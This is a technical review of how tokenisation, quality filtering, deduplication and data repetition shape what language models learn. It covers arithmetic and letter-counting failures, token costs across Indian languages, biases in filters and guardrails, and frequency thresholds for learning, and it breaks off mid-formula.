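On 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% when commas separated the digits into groups of three starting from the right instead of the left. GPT-4's rose from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the improvement was not due to the familiarity of commas. In a larger set of sums, grouping from the left was nearly as accurate as grouping from the right when the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer,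 GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums correct with left grouping. Its wrong answers nearly always had the correct length and first three digits, with a mistake in the fourth, where the second token begins. Singh and Strouse took this pattern as evidence that the model was following some flawed procedure, and not just guessing from similar sums.

Tokens also set the size of each step that a model has to learn. A model that writes 578 as one token must predict all three digits at once, and if it is wrong, the loss doesn't indicate which digit was wrong. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and varied the tokens of the question and the answer separately. The best models reached 100% accuracy when every digit was a separate token, and 85% when every number was a single token. Baeumel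 and colleagues attribute the difference to the answer tokens, because models with the same kind of answer tokens learned at a similar pace. The best models' accuracy fits this explanation less well, because single-digit tokens brought it close to 100% whether they were used only in the question (98.9%) or only in the answer (98.6%).

Developers still disagree about how best to tokenise numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models use single digits, while OpenAI's open models and newer versions of Llama have tokens for up to three. Multi-digit tokens no longer prevent accurate addition, at least on simple sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), two Llama 3 models with such tokens scored 100%, and Gemma 2, which uses single digits, scored 98.5%. Scale seems to have helped with longer numbers, since the effect of grouping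 digits from the left rather than the right was weaker in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, though it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which was probably smaller. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison in published work on the leading models of 2026. GPT-3.5 recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy when it first rewrote the sum with commas, and a model that can run a program doesn't need to do the addition itself.

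### Letters

A model receives each token as a number that doesn't show how the token is spelled. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the best-known example, "strawberry", which GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts into "st", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned from other text which letters each token contains. GPT-4o often got such questions wrong.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on character puzzles. When the models had to count the letters in an English word without first reasoning in writing, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Words with more tokens are usually longer too, so length may explain part of the drop. Comparing the words with random strings of the same length gives better evidence. Most comparisons showed no clear difference,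 but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did, whereas they should have been harder if unfamiliarity were the problem. Tokenizers split random strings into smaller pieces, of about 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for English words, so fewer letters are hidden in each token.

Language models miscount letters partly because tokenisation hides them and partly because counting is itself difficult. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors in counting a letter depended more on how often it occurred in the word than on how the tokeniser split the word.

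Larger models did better in the tests by Larni and colleagues, where accuracy on word length rose from 70% to 88% to 96% across Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Written reasoning also helps with this task, because spelling out a word produces its letters as separate tokens. It raised accuracy on the words with the most tokens from 46% to 75%, though it made one model worse at recognising palindromes. All the models did poorly at copying out the text between two given character positions in a document of several hundred words, which is trivial for a program. The best score was 6.75%.

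The leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly, perhaps partly because developers trained them on it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence of such training, along with examples from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still answered wrongly when given a misspelt or made-up word. These are a few selected failures, so they don't show how common the problem was then, and newer models have since replaced all three.

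### Models that read bytes

The most direct way to reveal the letters is to make every byte a token. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character three. The same text then becomes several times as many tokens. Partly for this reason, the leading models still rely almost entirely on tokens of several characters, as *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes, and byte-level models have usually learned less from the same amount of training.

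That gap has been closing. *Bolmo* (2025) converted existing models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to bytes, and they did well on character tasks and stayed competitive on standard tests. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did the same with Qwen3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, by cutting its vocabulary from 248,320 tokens to 384 and training it further for about a week on eight processors. Its score on a test of spelling and character manipulation rose from 75.2 to 84.0, and on a Chinese version from 81.6 to 93.9. Mathematics and programming scores hardly changed when the model answered without written reasoning, but it lost 4 to 6 points on some other tests and wrote Chinese at a quarter of its former speed. It also became worse at recalling how Chinese characters are pronounced and how many strokes they have, so access to a character's encoding evidently does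 not supply such facts.

Results are also mixed for small models trained from scratch. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared two models with 350 million parameters. The byte model was better at manipulating characters, the model with ordinary tokens was better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests, and they tied on the rest. Bytes may do better at larger sizes. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that byte-level transformers with some additional training techniques overtook ordinary ones as size increased. These byte-level models had in effect learned their own tokenizer, because certain positions inside them came to collect information about the surrounding bytes, much as a token stands for several characters.

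### Languages

Byte-pair encoding gives long tokens to whatever is frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary. This is usually English, so other languages get shorter tokens and need more of them. Arimbur and colleagues counted the tokens for 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated between English and the languages of India. The figures below give the number of tokens relative to English, so a value of 2 means twice as many.

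| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |

These ratios affect users because companies charge by the token and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service program handling 100,000 chats a month with GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia. The ratios also affect training, because a billion tokens of Odia contain much less text than a billion tokens of English.

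The problem persists in current models but is much smaller for the larger languages. A bigger model doesn't help, since the number of tokens depends only on the tokenizer. The improvement came from larger vocabularies built on more text in the languages concerned. The tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o has a vocabulary twice the size of GPT-4's and cut the figure for Hindi from 4.78 to 1.57, but didn't lower it for Santali, which has its own script. With the tokenizer that the Indian company Sarvam built for Indian languages, none of the 25 combinations of language and script in the study needed more than 2.5 times as many tokens as English.

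An unfamiliar script only partly explains the higher token counts. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet but needs nearly twice as many tokens as English with every tokenizer in the table. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Yoruba, also in Latin script, had the highest ratio of the languages it tested on GPT-4o's tokenizer. Byte-level models wouldn't remove the inequality, because Hindi, Odia and Santali characters take three bytes each, while English letters take one.

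## Quality filters and the removal of duplicates

Between extraction and tokenisation, developers discard most of the collected text. They aim to remove spam, pages in other languages, lists of product names and repeated copies of the same page. Some filters also target toxic language or dangerous subjects.

### How filters judge a page

The simplest filters are hand-written rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules used to build C4, a corpus made from a single snapshot of Common Crawl. They drop every line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark. They drop a whole page if it has fewer than five sentences, contains "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, or includes any word on a list of obscene terms. Together with a strict test for English, these rules cut 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion.

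Rules take little compute to run, but they are crude. The list of obscene words alone removed 30 million pages with 42 billion tokens. Those pages were on average more than three times as long as the pages that were kept, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. A single listed word can exclude an entire novel or medical guide.

Perplexity filtering measures a page's similarity to Wikipedia. Builders train a small model on Wikipedia to predict each word from the four before it, then compute the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per word) on every web page. An encyclopaedic page might have a loss of 5.5 and a perplexity of about 245, while a list of shoe sizes and prices might have a loss of 7.3 and a perplexity of about 1,480. The builders might then keep the third of the pages with the lowest perplexity.

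To train the quality classifier for GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended as the good set, and random web pages as the ordinary set. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. It gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights of those on the page to get a total z, and converts the total into a probability that the page belongs to the good set:

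P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The rebuilt filter assigned 91.7% of unseen text to the correct set. This accuracy measures how well the filter recognises the chosen examples, not whether those examples are good.

Two quality filters can rank websites differently even when both use Wikipedia as their model of good writing. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared how two such filters, a perplexity filter and a classifier, ranked 50 topic-based groups of websites. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.38, where 1 would mean they were identical. The perplexity filter's ranking was much closer to that of a program that identifies English text, with a correlation of 0.86.

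The newest kind of filter uses a language model to grade each page against a prompt describing the desired text, such as clear explanations suitable for teaching. Because grading billions of pages with a large model takes a lot of computation, builders usually have it grade a sample and train a small classifier to reproduce the grades. *TBDFiltering* (2026) tested a method of this type by training models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens each. Models trained on the filtered text did better on eight common tests than models trained on a random selection from the same three web corpora.

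Together, these kinds of filters remove nearly all of the crawl. Mohri and colleagues applied several to a random sample of Common Crawl and counted what was left. They applied each of the first three filters below separately. The RefinedWeb rules include all three, and DCLM-Baseline starts from the text that those rules keep.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of common words such as "the", "of" and "with" | 50.4% |
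| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a small classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Pages that pass the three filters above and other similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Pages that also survive the removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Much of the removed text is in languages other than English. Of the text that passes the English filter, a little under half survives the remaining rules, and about one token in 13 reaches DCLM-Baseline.

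### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find, but many copies on the web differ slightly, for instance in the date or the menu. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so builders use a shortcut called MinHash. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, a study by researchers at Apple and elsewhere, used the following version:

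1. A program lists every run of five consecutive tokens on a page. The overlap s between two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs on both pages together.
2. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The program keeps only the smallest number for the page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability s, because each of their runs is equally likely to produce it.
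3. The program repeats this with 126 hash functions and sorts the results into 14 groups of nine. If all nine numbers in any group match, it treats the two pages as duplicates.

The probability that two pages count as duplicates is therefore

1 − (1 − s⁹)¹⁴

This is about 3% for an overlap of 0.5, 44% for 0.7, 87% for 0.8 and 99.9% for 0.9. The program can look up matching groups in an index, so it never has to compare most pairs.

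Removing duplicates reduces memorisation. Training minimises the average loss over the training text, so a passage that occurs 1,000 times has 1,000 times the weight of one that occurs once, and memorising it word for word lowers the average much more. Fang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing duplicates reduced memorisation and privacy risks and improved performance.

The number of duplicates grows with the corpus. Builders of very large corpora usually split them into parts and remove duplicates only within each part, so copies in different parts remain. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of the documents in one version of DCLM-Baseline were near-duplicates, compared with 83% in a version made from 20 times as much of the crawl.

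But removing all of these copies doesn't always produce a better model. Fang and colleagues cut DCLM-Baseline down to 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version. Guessing on the MMLU exam gives a score of about 25%.

| How the sample was made | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole groups of copies, so that many copies remain | 34.1 | 25.1 |
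| Remove all duplicates, then pick documents at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Pick documents at random, so that few copies remain | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep only documents with at least seven copies, one copy of each | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Keep one copy of the documents that rank best on both classifier score and number of copies | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Training on many copies of the same document was clearly the worst choice. But in this filtered corpus, documents with many copies were better training text than those with few, perhaps because people repost what they find useful. Random sampling favors documents with many copies, unless all duplicates are removed first, which gives every document the same chance of being picked. The number of copies therefore helps to judge a document's quality, even if the model should be trained on only one copy.

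### Whose writing filters remove

Filtering pages by lists of banned words removes some groups' writing far more than others'. Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate the dialect of pages that C4's list of obscene terms had removed or kept. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It also disproportionately removed writing about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people.

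A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested four pretraining filters: the same list, a list of slurs called Hatebase, the toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. The team ran all seven systems on sentences from about 103,000 English web pages and compared the results for sentences that mentioned different groups of people. The figures below are the percentages of those sentences that each system flagged. HateBERT flagged less than 1% for every group.

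| Sentences mentioning | C4's word list | Slur list | Dolma classifier | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 66.9 | 5.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
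| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

Stranisci and colleagues found that C4's word list and the three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often than those about cisgender people and men. The slur list and the Dolma classifier showed no such pattern, and both flagged sentences about Central America less often than sentences about Western Europe. These figures do not support their conclusion that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often.

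The audit describes the percentages as shares of the sentences about a group that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not of all web sentences about that group. If so, a high figure for one filter may only mean that the other three rarely flag sentences about that group. But the description doesn't quite fit the numbers, because the four filters' figures for cisgender people add up to 77%, and they would total at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged. Figures close to 100%, as for Central America, could come from many similar pages, such as adult advertisements.

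Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences to test whether people would agree with the systems. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, but one student wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose health information. The team chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong. The two students also agreed only moderately with each other.

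The filters also missed a good deal. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail marked between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Those marked by Llama-Guard mostly concerned privacy and intellectual property, which none of the four filters targets. But MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the filters were designed to catch.

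Quality classifiers can exclude people without a word list. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on newspaper articles from 968 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small. Doubling local home values raised the average score by 1 percentage point, as did a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

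Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter did not distinguish factually reliable news sites from unreliable ones, and it scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below amateur fan fiction. High "quality" scores mostly reflected a certain range of subjects and a formal style.

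Lucy and colleagues found the same dependence on subject in a much larger collection of 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. They simulated a strict filter that kept only the top 10% of pages and a loose one that removed only the bottom 10%. With a classifier like the one used to filter GPT-3's training data, the strict filter kept 37% of game developers' pages, and the loose filter removed 33% of home inspectors'. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, though this effect was small.

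One widely used language identification program was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page connected with Eastern Asia as one connected with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages contained foreign names that the program mistook for another language, while others mixed languages. Contrary to expectation, nearly all the filters scored pages by individuals above pages by organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relation to the scores of its pages.

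These four studies measured what filters remove, but none trained one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, the comparison Frauen and colleagues recommend. If a filter removes 42% of one dialect and 6.2% of another, the first becomes about 38% rarer relative to the second. How much this harms a model's understanding of the first dialect depends on how much of that dialect remains and how much the model can learn from related text. Some writers want their text removed, as Lucy and colleagues note, because they don't want companies to train models on it.

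### Training without a filter

If filters lose so much, it is worth asking whether models need them. Mohri and colleagues tested this by training on a random sample of Common Crawl, with no quality filter or even a language filter, and on filtered versions of the same sample. They wanted to know the best result that each dataset could give if computing power were no obstacle. They defined the best achievable loss of a dataset D as

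L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(A(D, M, N))

Here A is the training procedure, M the number of parameters, N the number of training steps, and ℓ the trained model's loss on separate test text. In practice, the researchers trained many models of different sizes for different lengths of time and took the lowest loss. They averaged each model's loss over three test corpora: C4, educational web pages, and synthetic text.

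The main experiment used a pool of about 670 million tokens and the five filters in the table of survival rates. All of the models could go through their text many times. For a tiny model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered pool was worse than four of the five filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner.

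The comparison put DCLM-Baseline at a disadvantage, because 2.1% of the pool is only about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than remained after filtering with the RefinedWeb rules. The unfiltered pool still gave better results with enough training.

Unfiltered text needed much more training to overtake filtered text when the pool was larger. With a model of 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered pool overtook the version filtered with the RefinedWeb rules after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training. With a model of 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text overtook the filtered text in the smallest pool, but not in the largest, however long the model trained.

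The researchers then added junk to the pool. In one version, it was more web pages with the words of each page shuffled. In another, it was strings of 10,000 invented "words" made of randomly chosen letters. Both kinds of junk made the smallest model worse. A model with 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion training tokens, did better with the shuffled pages than without them, unless there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text. Mohri and colleagues expected even that mixture to give better results than the original pool with more training. The invented words did little harm to large models, and a small amount helped slightly.

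Shuffled text can help because it preserves information about which words occur together. Scrambling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" in the same document. A large model can apparently also detect that a document is scrambled and learn less about word order from it. It can't do this for the first word of a document, because there is no earlier text to indicate scrambling, and the shuffled text did not help with first words.

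False statements should be more harmful than nonsense, because a model can't easily tell them apart from true ones. Mohri and colleagues give a simplified formula for when a filter helps with a question that has one right answer. Let p be the probability that a model trained on unfiltered text gives to the right answer. Let r be the fraction of relevant text with wrong answers that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction with right answers that it keeps. The filter then lowers the loss by

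−ln(p + (1 − p) × r)

Suppose p is 0.5 and the filter keeps 20% of the text with right answers and 10% of the text with wrong ones, so that r is 0.5. The loss falls by 0.29. If p is already 0.9, the same filter lowers the loss by only 0.05. With p still at 0.9, a stricter filter that happens to keep wrong answers at twice the rate of right ones has an r of 2 and raises the loss by 0.10.

The benefit of a filter therefore depends on how much of the web is wrong. In a small check, the researchers matched web pages to exam questions by keywords and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. On average, 2.03 pages supported the correct answer to an astronomy question and 0.14 contradicted it. The three other subjects they report showed a similar or larger imbalance. But the check covered only a few subjects with rare keywords, so errors may be common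 in other subjects.

### The forecast for the whole crawl

To estimate when filtering would stop helping for the full 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues extended the trend from their experiments. They measured computing power in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. Training takes roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

They made one forecast assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another assuming four passes over the text. In both, the whole crawl would match text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules at about 10³⁰ operations. With four passes, this implies a model of roughly 170 trillion parameters, about 300 times as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra has.

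Mohri and colleagues put the largest known pretraining runs in May 2026 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, citing a 2025 document from the company xAI. Their forecast of the computation needed is 2,000 times higher. Even the run of 10²⁹ operations that they cite as a forecast for 2030 would provide only a tenth of that amount. Newer runs may well exceed the 2025 figure, but the gap is still too wide for that to matter.

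The forecast is also a long extrapolation, since the full crawl is 24,000 times as large as the biggest pool in the experiments. Duplicates make it less certain, because a small random sample contains few of them, while four passes over the full crawl would show a model some documents hundreds of times. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't expect it to change their general conclusion. They also tested only standard transformers and left out post-training.

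### Repeating good text

A builder with a limited budget can also filter strictly and train on the surviving text several times. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) argued against this, recommending that builders collect more text and go through it once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that about four passes over a corpus were nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text, but that further passes helped less and less.

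Fang and colleagues compared training repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered dataset with training once on a larger, less filtered one. DCLM-Baseline consists of roughly the best tenth of the RefinedWeb text, as scored by a classifier. For the same amount of training, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better test results than one pass over RefinedWeb. This held at several levels of computing power, up to a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens.

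The result depended on doubling the weight decay, a training setting that continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes it harder for the model to memorise individual documents. The largest model's average score after ten passes was 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with double. New text of the same quality would still have been better, as a single pass over ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550.

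The number of useful passes depends on the dataset's size and on the model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) trained models for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens and found that the larger datasets could be repeated more before the benefit shrank. Fang and colleagues found that if the model grows while the amount of training stays the same, repeating the strict corpus becomes less attractive compared with a single pass over the looser one.

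This choice matters more in languages with less text than English. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) started from 496 million German web pages and used three classifiers to select coherent, informative and educational text. About 5% of the pages passed all three, leaving 28 billion tokens. The team then trained each model on 100 billion tokens, either by making 3.6 passes over the selected text or by making a single pass over randomly chosen pages.

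| Training text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.35 |
| Coherent pages only | 100 billion | 1 | 36.48 |
| Pages that passed all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.24 |
| Half random pages, then half strictly filtered | 78 billion | 1.3 | 37.64 |
| Another team's strictly filtered corpus | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.14 |

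These figures are for models with 350 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the lead of the strictly filtered text over random pages grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1 points. Aynetdinov and colleagues also doubled the smaller models' training to 200 billion tokens, which meant 7.2 passes over the filtered text. The filtered text stayed well ahead, even though the other model was trained only on new pages. After fine-tuning on instructions, the smaller model trained on filtered text for 100 billion tokens answered 14.4% of prompts correctly, compared with 9.1% for the one trained on random pages.

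Strict filtering alone wasn't enough, since the other team's corpus did worse than random pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that its builders used for grading. Their own comparison has a flaw, because they built a separate tokenizer for each corpus. The tokenizer for the strictly filtered text used fewer tokens per word, so 100 billion tokens of that text contained about 13% more words than the same number of tokens of random pages. That could explain some of the lead, but probably not most of it, because doubling the amount of random text did not close the gap.

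### Why the results differ

The studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they assume different amounts of computing power. Fang's and Aynetdinov's teams fixed the amount of training, so every poor page took the place of a better one. Mohri's team let training continue until a model had learned nearly everything it could from the text, and a poor page then took up training time but still added something. When Mohri's team used little computing power, their unfiltered pool was the worst choice.

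Their trend predicts the German result, though only roughly, because the German pages had already been through some basic cleaning. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about ten passes over a pool of 10 billion tokens before unfiltered text did better than filtered text, and larger pools needed more passes. A single pass over 100 billion tokens of German is far too little for unfiltered text to do better. Fang and colleagues similarly expected that if text became much scarcer than computing power, repeating the more loosely filtered corpus a couple of times would beat repeating the strictly filtered one many times.

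Model size matters because a small model has to use the same few parameters for good and bad text, while a large one has room to represent them separately. Size also determines how soon a strictly filtered corpus runs out. The larger German model had 28 unique tokens per parameter and still gained from further passes. Fang's largest model had only two, and after ten passes its scores were well below those from training on new text.

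The measure of success explains less, but it affects the size of the benefit. Mohri's team mainly measured how well models predict varied text, while the other two teams used tests, many on school or exam subjects. A filter that selects educational pages should help most on such questions. In the German study, the strictly filtered text raised the score on easy school science questions by 9.5 points, but it did slightly worse than text filtered only for coherence on a test of predicting the last word of a story. Mohri and colleagues also cite research in which a quality classifier improved test scores without improving the prediction of high-quality text. In their own experiments, however, the noisy scores on three simple tests followed roughly the same trend as the loss. Changing the measure would therefore probably not remove the advantage of unfiltered text at very high computing power,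 but it could change the point where that advantage begins.

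## How often a pattern must appear to be learned

Experiments that control how often a pattern occurs suggest that no single threshold determines whether a model learns it, because the amount of data required depends on the size of the model and the rest of the corpus. This applies whether the threshold is a number of examples, such as a thousand, or a share of the training text, such as 1%. The claim that models do well only on subjects with plenty of data is hard to test until someone defines "plenty".

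### Early evidence that frequency matters

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the training corpus of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They then asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, with two solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points. A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on these two differed by more than 20 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times, so a shortage of examples in the ordinary sense can't explain the lower accuracy on them. Part of the gap may arise because round numbers such as 10 and 20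 are both common and easy to multiply.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did a similar study of facts. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. As this count rose from 10 to 10,000 across questions, the accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25% to above 55%. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the team trained one smaller model on C4 and another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on the questions that had lost many documents. The counts are rough, because only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

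*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) extended the argument to tasks and answers, proposing that a system trained to predict text should do better when the task is common and when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text. Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, are a good test because the procedure is the same for every shift, but a shift of 13 is common on the internet and a shift of 12 is rare. The performance of language models in 2023 depended on both how common the task was and how likely the answer was.

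These effects are weaker in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But a gap between common and rare tasks reappeared on harder problems. Accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. These figures are for a model from September 2024, and current models are far more capable.

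Models' weakness on rare shifts seems to come partly from how they approach the task. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that more explicit instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained how to continue from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. *MemoReason* (2026) found no clear frequency effect in a reasoning version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Replacing the names in 100 documents with invented ones didn't clearly reduce accuracy more when the original names were common in the training text. However, the model was reasoning about a document it had been given, which depends less on memory than answering Kandpal's questions does.

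### The utility rule

None of these studies can establish how often a pattern must appear to be learned. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derive an exact answer for a simplified network, then look for the same behaviour in language models.

They start from the loss formula that Merrill and colleagues also used, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. With unlimited text, the last term vanishes but A/N^α remains. If the formula still holds at that extreme, which is uncertain, a small model ends with a higher loss than a large one however much text it is trained on. The large model must then be able to learn something from the text that the small one can't.

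To find out what, Huang and colleagues trained networks on 32 tasks at once. Each task is to calculate certain outputs from a list of input numbers, and each depends on its own features, meaning combinations of the inputs that help to produce the answer. The network first has to compress the whole input into N numbers (here N is the network's width, not its parameter count) and then work out every answer from those. It has no room for all the features. Let π be a task's share of the training examples and λ the strength of one of its features, meaning how much that feature contributes to the task's answers. The utility of the feature is

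u = π × λ

Each feature the network leaves out raises the average loss by exactly that feature's utility, so the loss is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task and a rare task each have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The table ranks the features by utility for two mixtures.

| Rank | Shares of 95% and 5% | Utility | Shares of 85% and 15% | Utility |
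|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1 | 0.950 | Common task, feature 1 | 0.850 |
| 2 | Common task, feature 2 | 0.238 | Common task, feature 2 | 0.213 |
| 3 | Common task, feature 3 | 0.106 | Rare task, feature 1 | 0.150 |
| 4 | Common task, feature 4 | 0.059 | Common task, feature 3 | 0.094 |
| 5 | Rare task, feature 1 | 0.050 | Common task, feature 4 | 0.053 |
| 6 | Common task, feature 5 | 0.038 | Rare task, feature 2 | 0.038 |

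When the rare task makes up 5% of the mixture, its most important feature ranks fifth overall, so a network needs a width of 5 to learn it. A network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task. At a 15% share, the same feature ranks third, so a width of 3 is enough. Learning the rare task's second most important feature takes a width of 10 at a 5% share and 6 at a 15% share.

The number of examples doesn't appear in the rule. A network of width 4 that trained on a billion examples of the rare task and 19 billion of the common one would still reach its lowest loss by ignoring the rare task. Huang and colleagues checked this by training some of their networks ten times as long as usual. The tasks that a narrow network had not learned by the usual stopping point stayed unlearned.

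The order in which networks learn features depends on a task's complexity as well as its frequency. A complex task spreads its strength over many features, so even a fairly common task can have features of low utility. In experiments that varied both complexity and frequency, networks learned some features of a rarer task before some features of a more frequent one, as the rule predicts.

In this setting, a network of width N has "abundant data" on a feature if the feature's utility is among the N highest in the mixture.

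### Why frequent tasks overwrite rare ones

A small network does learn something from each example of a rare task, but it loses the gain before the next one arrives. Huang and colleagues show this with a single neuron and two tasks. The neuron starts out almost aligned with the common task's feature. An example of the rare task turns it by a small angle θ₀ towards the rare task's feature, and every example of the common task then turns it part of the way back. After G common examples, the angle that remains is about

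θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

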